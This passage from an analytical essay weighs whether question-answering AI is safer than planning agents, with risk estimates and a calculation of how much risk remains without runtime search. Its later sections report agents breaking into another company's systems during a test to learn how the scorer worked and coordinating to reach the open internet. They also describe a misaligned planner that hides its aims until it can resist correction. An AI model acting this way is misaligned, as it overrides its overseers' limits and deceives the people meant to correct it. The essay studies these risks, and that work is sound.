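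Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to look at learns more from the same effort. For example, a model that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would learn more by asking for more photographs of cats. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to play Go like a good professional by predicting human moves, and became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that no human game had reached. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

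The economic half of this argument has held up well. The half about intelligence is weaker because Gwern uses "action" very broadly. His examples include attention, a mechanism that lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input. A weather model that gives more weight to one satellite image than another has become more efficient, but it has no goals about the weather. The claim about the best possible agent also doesn't show that, on a limited training budget, an agent would outperform a system that only answers questions.

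Some people who expect agents to be built reply that tools and agents will specialise, and that most of an agent's intelligence will still come from a large model that learned only to predict. Almost all the computing used to train GPT-3.5 (99.9%, by one estimate) went into predicting text from a fixed collection, and a small amount of further training turned the predictor into a useful chatbot. The share is probably lower for current models, because developers now devote much more computing to reinforcement learning. Specialisation would also do little for safety, because if the predictor takes 99.9% of the computing, anyone who has one can build the rest with about a thousandth of the total.

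Gwern's argument requires only a few people to switch from AI tools to agents. He accepts that laws and fear of disasters could slow the switch, but expects the pressure to remain, because whoever switches first gains an advantage over everyone who keeps using tools.

### When the best plan is an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier studied ways to control oracles, argues that a tool's advice could lead to its becoming an agent even without competition. He imagines asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources its owner has. Those resources include the tool itself, which is intelligent and perhaps able to improve itself, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. The plan might describe this indirectly, for example as copying the software into another system, or arranging for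 people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

A commenter objected that a tool told to do something limited and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that keeps going. Armstrong replied that the tool could stop after suggesting a plan, and that the plan could be to build an agent. He conceded that he could show this only in a toy example, and that how far it applied to real systems was a much longer question.

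The argument fits a tool that searches over plans, as Google Maps searches over routes. Such a tool would rank the agent first simply because it scores highest, so Armstrong goes too far in calling the tool "motivated". A predictor can give the same advice without such a search. Suppose a shop asks a model how to answer 10,000 customer emails a month. People who write about this problem usually recommend automating it, so the model will probably suggest connecting itself to the inbox. The owner can say no, but most owners will follow the advice because it is sensible. An agreement among AI companies would do little to prevent this if customers could make the connection themselves.

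### Agents that arrive with good advisers

Many early writers on AI risk expected agents to begin as poor planners and improve slowly, so that people would see clumsy misbehaviour that did little damage before anything dangerous. But if answer-only models become excellent planners and forecasters first, an agent built later can consult them from its first day. In this argument, the ability that exists before the agent is built is a *planning overhang*, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which computers powerful enough for advanced AI exist before anyone writes the software.

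Consulting the same models should help people defend themselves, but agents gain more from them. A model that plans as well as a person adds little to what people can already do, but a great deal to an agent that couldn't otherwise plan. Some conclude that developers should build agents quickly and hold back tools that plan, so that agents arrive while the models they can consult are still weak. If they are right, making tools more reliable would have drawbacks as well as benefits, even when safety researchers do it.

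This advice assumes that people will build capable agents despite any agreement not to. It is less relevant now that the same models both answer questions and act, so the two abilities have improved together. The overhang would be largest if the world built only tools for ten years and somebody then broke the agreement. The tools would have had ten years of improvement, but the world would have little experience of controlling agents.

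### Using the same tools for safety

The same answers could speed up work on making agents safe. Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky's prediction that a very capable tool could help so much with this work that it would make earlier efforts irrelevant. Steve, the blogger who once defended oracles, suggested asking an oracle how to design a safe agent. LawZero's Predictor could also serve as a guardrail by checking what agents propose to do.

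Whether this speedup reduces the danger depends on what else speeds up. Suppose it would take six years to build dangerous agents and eight to learn how to control them. If AI that answers questions speeds up both by a factor of 1.67, the agents arrive after 3.6 years and the means of control after 4.8. The gap between them shrinks from two years to 1.2, but it starts sooner. To close it, safety research would have to speed up by a factor of about 2.2. Laws and treaties may not speed up at all. If an international agreement takes seven years however fast research goes, it would arrive 3.4 years after the agents instead of one year after.

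Safety research may also gain less from AI than other research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when researchers make a model run faster. It is much harder to check that an agent will behave well in untested situations. Anthropic does report a success with a safety question, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible results, while a team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The agents also designed and ran the experiments, so the result shows little about what an answer-only model could do.

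This case requires less agreement than a ban on agents would. The leading developers would have to devote enough of their tools' help to safety and be far enough ahead of their rivals to wait for the results.

### Holding everyone to tools

Steve argued that competition is a reason to agree on tools rather than give up on them. Somebody will always be able to gain by building a more powerful and less safe AI, he said, so the world has to agree to stop somewhere. He thought oracles were a good place to stop because they could already provide many of the benefits of advanced AI, including new technology and better decisions. He also thought that stopping there would leave a technical barrier, because a rogue employee might be able to make a safe agent dangerous by deleting the code that asks for permission, whereas an oracle would need more work. He admitted that the barrier was probably not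 very high. It would be very low if turning a predictor into an agent costs a thousandth of what the predictor cost.

Commenters doubted that such an agreement would last. A government or company that had gained from each software upgrade would insist that the next one was still within the rules, especially if a competitor was about to make the same upgrade. Human approval could become a formality where reacting quickly is an advantage. One commenter suggested controlling the supply of chips, which come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity, but warned that unused chips could pile up and make progress very sudden if the controls failed.

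Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Steve's rule that AI may only put pixels on a screen would be easier to check in products on sale, but a company could still use an agent in its own research, where it would be very valuable and hard for an auditor to find.

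## How far published risk estimates depend on search at runtime

An agreement to stop at AI that only answers questions would mean giving up a lot, so it matters how much risk it would remove. Published estimates of the risk from AI range from a fraction of a percent to about 50 percent. Most of the people who gave them never had to say whether the AI they had in mind would search over outcomes. They were also estimating the risk of different disasters over different periods, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing what question it answered.

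### Carlsmith's six claims

Carlsmith states his assumptions more openly than most. In 2021 he divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The claims concern APS systems, meaning highly capable AI that plans and understands how power works.

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
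| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. He warns that the figure is unstable. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind, and choosing low or high values for the six claims moved it between about 1% and 40%.

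All six claims concern APS systems, so the product of their probabilities leaves out any harm from AI that doesn't plan. On Carlsmith's figures, there is a 13% chance that APS systems become possible but nobody has a strong incentive to build them, and other kinds of AI do the work instead. The calculation adds no risk for that case because he did not set out to examine it. He also leaves out cases in which AI empowers the wrong people. He says he would be a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century, if one of the claims turned out to be false, but that remark is about power-seeking AI, not misuse.

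Ruling out runtime search might not reduce his 5% to zero either, because his planning condition is looser than the four steps of search. A network that had learned a planner's habits might meet that condition without comparing any outcomes. He had no reason to estimate how much of the risk comes from such systems.

The estimate also depends heavily on whether people build planners. If we treat the first two claims as certain and leave the other four unchanged, the product is about 10%, nearly twice the original figure. This adjustment is reasonable to consider in 2026 because the leading systems plan and act, and companies sell them for those abilities, though Carlsmith's definition also requires them to outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.

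*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) follows a similar chain. One of its claims is that some systems will know they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. A predictor without goals could know this too. But the later steps require systems that seek power to achieve goals that conflict with ours, so this argument does not cover misuse either.

### Surveys that ask for a single number

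The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known survey of AI researchers since 2016. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records that the 2023 edition asked for the probability of AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

The latest edition appeared in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The doubling of the median probably overstates the change. The mean rose by only about two points, and because many people answer in round numbers, a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

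AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024, before most of the agents now in use existed. About 10% of the nearly 20,000 people invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of those replies. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where it found its sample.

The survey question doesn't mention how the catastrophe would happen. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in an earlier edition and regretted it, objects to this. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The survey does measure that. But one respondent who answers 10% may be imagining a planner that escapes control, and another may be imagining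 a dictator with very good advisers, so nobody can work out from their answers how much risk would remain without search.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that wording has a large effect on surveys like this. In the latest AI Impacts survey, for example, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098.

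Estimates also depend on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a slightly reworded version of the extinction question, and the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure. People who attend such an event are probably more worried about AI than most.

Agreement between sources can mislead. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and they agreed with one another far more closely than human experts do. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published polls, so their answers add almost no evidence.

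The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked forecasters and experts about threats to humanity, produced a lower figure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as roughly a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. This is consistent with Carlsmith's 5%, because people could permanently lose power without dying out. Saeri and colleagues also note that experts in a field often give much higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

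### Estimates that separate the causes

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives separate risk estimates for unaligned AI and for engineered pandemics. He divides the hazards by type, not by whether AI contributed, so a pandemic caused by a virus that somebody made with a chatbot's advice would count as an engineered pandemic. Considering only how much of Ord's AI figure would remain without search would therefore miss one of the main dangers of a system that answers questions.

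Saeri and colleagues come closer to the distinction we need. Between September and November 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 participants considered 24 risks and rated the severity only of those within their expertise. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

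The table shows the average probability of the worst level. One column assumes that companies and governments carry on as they are, and the other assumes that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

| Risk | Carrying on as now | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
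| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |

On these figures, the experts worried about misuse at least as much as about AI with goals of its own, and they expected practical efforts to reduce both risks by similar proportions. But the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, so the order could easily be reversed.

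The rows overlap, so we can't add them up. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The dangerous capabilities category covers harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and ordinary failures, so we can't divide it by whether the AI searches. The weapons category also includes autonomous weapons and other systems that act on their own, some of which might search.

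The threshold for a catastrophe is also fairly low, at more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion by the figure Carlsmith uses. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments, which set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. The difference in thresholds probably explains most of the gap between these estimates and the experts', though the experts also work on AI risk and may be more worried than others.

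Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked a question that fits our purpose better. In August 2020 they asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and then to say how likely it was that each of several scenarios had happened. Seventy-five of the 135 people they contacted replied. The five named scenarios were:

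- **Superintelligence**: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- **Influence-seeking AI**: training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and people eventually lose control of them.
- **Easy-to-measure goals**: AI pursues targets that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
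- **War**: people fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without AI.
- **Misuse**: one or more people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other scenarios". The mean was between 15% and 18% for each named scenario and 25% for the others. So respondents as a group did not think that takeover by a planner was the only serious possibility, or even clearly the most likely one.

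Respondents disagreed strongly, which the averages do not show. Each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

The survey's definition of a catastrophe was also very broad. It included cases in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls far short of its potential. A commenter pointed out that it would even include a nuclear war that better use of AI could have prevented. Clarke and colleagues confirmed that they had meant to include this but agreed that their instructions should have been clearer. The survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so it is a better guide to the range of opinion than to current views.

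### Working out a surviving share

These scenarios let us set out a calculation, though none of the surveys supplies all the numbers for it. The surviving share is the part of a risk estimate that would remain if no AI system searched over outcomes at runtime. For each scenario, let *w* be its weight, the chance that this is the scenario that happens if there is a catastrophe. Let *p* be the part of that scenario's probability that needs no runtime search. Then

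surviving share = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

The values in the table are illustrative guesses at how much of each risk would remain without search at runtime. I give superintelligence 0, because the scenario depends on one system planning better than everyone else. Influence-seeking AI gets 0.1, since imitation or trained habit might produce some of the same behaviour. The scenario with easy-to-measure goals gets 0.8, because an organisation can use a model that only predicts and do the optimising itself, much as in gradual disempowerment. War gets 0.9, since people decide to fight. Misuse gets 0.7, because good advice is enough for some attacks, while others would need AI that plans and adapts on its own.

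| Scenario | Part needing no search | Equal weights | Contribution | Weights of someone worried about takeover | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 0 | 20% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Influence-seeking AI | 0.1 | 20% | 2% | 30% | 3% |
| Easy-to-measure goals | 0.8 | 20% | 16% | 10% | 8% |
| War | 0.9 | 20% | 18% | 10% | 9% |
| Misuse | 0.7 | 20% | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| **Surviving share** | | | **50%** | | **27%** |

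If the total risk were 10%, ruling out search would reduce it to 5% with equal weights and 2.7% with the other weights. The equal weights are close to the survey's averages if we ignore "other scenarios".

The surviving share depends most on how much weight the two scenarios in which AI takes control for itself receive. Starting from equal weights, moving ten points to those two from the other three lowers the share by about 7.5 points, while changing the part for any one scenario by 0.1 moves it by only two. Doubts about the parts have a comparable effect only if they apply to several scenarios at once. For example, halving the parts for measurable goals, war and misuse reduces the share from 50% to 26%.

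Respondents would get very different answers even if they agreed on how much of each scenario's risk remains without search at runtime. Someone who puts 70% on superintelligence and divides the rest equally would find that about 19% of the total risk remains, while someone who puts 70% on war would get 75%. They disagree about which catastrophe is likely, and learning more about how AI models work inside would only partly settle that.

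The "other scenarios" add uncertainty. If they have a quarter of the weight and the five named scenarios have 15% each, the share of risk that depends on search could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%, depending on how much of that quarter needs search. A fairly cheap survey could improve on these guesses by asking people who give a probability of catastrophe what it would be if no AI searched over outcomes.

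### One developer or all of them

The surviving share describes a world in which every developer gives up search. If only one does, the total risk may hardly change.

Suppose the total risk is 10%, half of it depends on search, and five developers each contribute one percentage point of that half. If one of them stops building systems that search, the total falls to 9%. But its customers still want agents, so many would switch to the other four. If that adds a percentage point to the risk from those four, the total returns to 10%, even though the first developer's own products are safer.

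The developer most willing to give up search is likely to be among the more careful ones, whose agents added less than average to the risk. Carlsmith expects less responsible developers to use risky systems first and pressure the rest to follow or fall behind. He adds that if making AI safe is expensive or reduces its capability, cautious people are at a disadvantage, including those who want to use safe systems to defend against unsafe ones. A developer that sells only an oracle might therefore lose influence over what the others do.

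A developer still has reasons to forgo building agents before its rivals do. If it is far ahead of them, its share of the risk may be much larger than a fifth. Not building an agent removes the risk that someone will steal it. The developer could also show regulators that a company can make money from systems that only answer questions, which would make a general rule easier to defend.

The surviving share would be a better guide if every developer gave up search, but it would still assume that nothing else changes. Money that now goes into agents would probably go into better predictors, which would be more useful to people with bad aims. Some attackers who would have used agents would get advice from predictors instead. On the other hand, part of the danger of war comes from countries racing to build powerful agents, and an effective ban could slow the race. The net effect could go either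 way, so the share is at best a starting point.

### Agents that acted outside their scope

The case for blaming search became stronger in 2026, when several developers reported that their agents had taken unauthorised actions. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, describes the most prominent incident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

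This is close to what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, but access to outside systems can help with many goals, including doing well on a test. METR investigated and judged that the main aim seemed to be to find out how the test's scorer worked. So an ordinary objective led to a break-in, and people noticed the scale of the agents' cooperation only afterwards. Earlier worries about such behaviour relied much more on argument and on small, artificial experiments.

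The incidents are weaker evidence that search inside the models caused the behaviour. Training may have rewarded agents for getting past obstacles until they did so out of habit, without comparing the results of different actions. As with the chess networks, we can't tell from behaviour alone whether they searched. But the distinction may matter little to someone deciding whether to connect such a system to the internet, since a habit of breaking into computers is also dangerous.

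Using the same models only to answer questions would have prevented this kind of accident. A model that can only return text to a person can't open a connection, run an attack or coordinate with hundreds of copies. A person would have had to carry out each step and could have noticed that the target was another company. This protection comes from taking away the model's ability to act, so it would work even if the model searched internally. A model that didn't search but could run code would lack this protection.

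Limiting a model to answering questions would do much less to stop people who want to cause harm. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Anthropic and Google have revealed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons. Someone could make such an attempt by asking questions, and a hacker could run whatever code the model wrote.

International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". The methods he listed included causing chaos just by talking to people and designing viruses. A system that only answers questions could help with both. But he added that AI could find countless other ways to get rid of us "if it wanted to". A predictor without goals would have no such motive, so a person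 would have to supply it.

### Recoverable harm and permanent loss of control

Even if 50% of the estimated risk remained without search at runtime, the remaining harms might be less severe. A terrible pandemic or financial collapse may leave enough people and institutions to rebuild, but a permanent loss of control is irreversible by definition.

Harm from agents can also be recoverable. Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's first four claims gives about a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI does more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. Including his fifth claim, that humanity permanently loses control, lowers this to about 5.4%. He therefore expects humanity to keep or regain control in roughly 60% of the futures where AI does that much damage. He thinks serious incidents would lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, and he points out that nuclear accidents greatly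 reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States.

He expects the other 40% to go badly because a misaligned planner can work against the correction. It could behave well for years after its release and seek power only once people were too weak or too distracted to stop it. Unlike a virus, a person using an oracle can also decide to wait, but will eventually die and will usually need helpers.

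The Delphi figures can illustrate how much misuse's share of the risk depends on how often each kind of catastrophe is permanent. The experts gave 21% for misuse (weapons and cyberattacks) and about 17% for AI pursuing its own goals. If we ignore the overlap, misuse accounts for 55% of the two combined. If, purely for illustration, one in ten catastrophes caused by misaligned AI were permanent but only one in 100 of those caused by misuse, misuse would account for about 11% of the permanent ones. If one in 20 misuse catastrophes were permanent instead, misuse would account for 38%.

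Misuse could cause permanent harm. An engineered pandemic could in principle kill everyone, and a dictator whose soldiers and police were machines might found a regime that nobody could overthrow. Saeri and colleagues put "authoritarian lock-in" at the same level as a million deaths, but admit that it may be closer to 100 million deaths. If so, their figures understate how much the concentration of power matters.

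Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A government that shares this concern has a strong reason to restrict agents first, even if it expects most disasters to come from people misusing AI. A health ministry preparing for an epidemic has less reason to, because an epidemic can overwhelm its hospitals without being irreversible.
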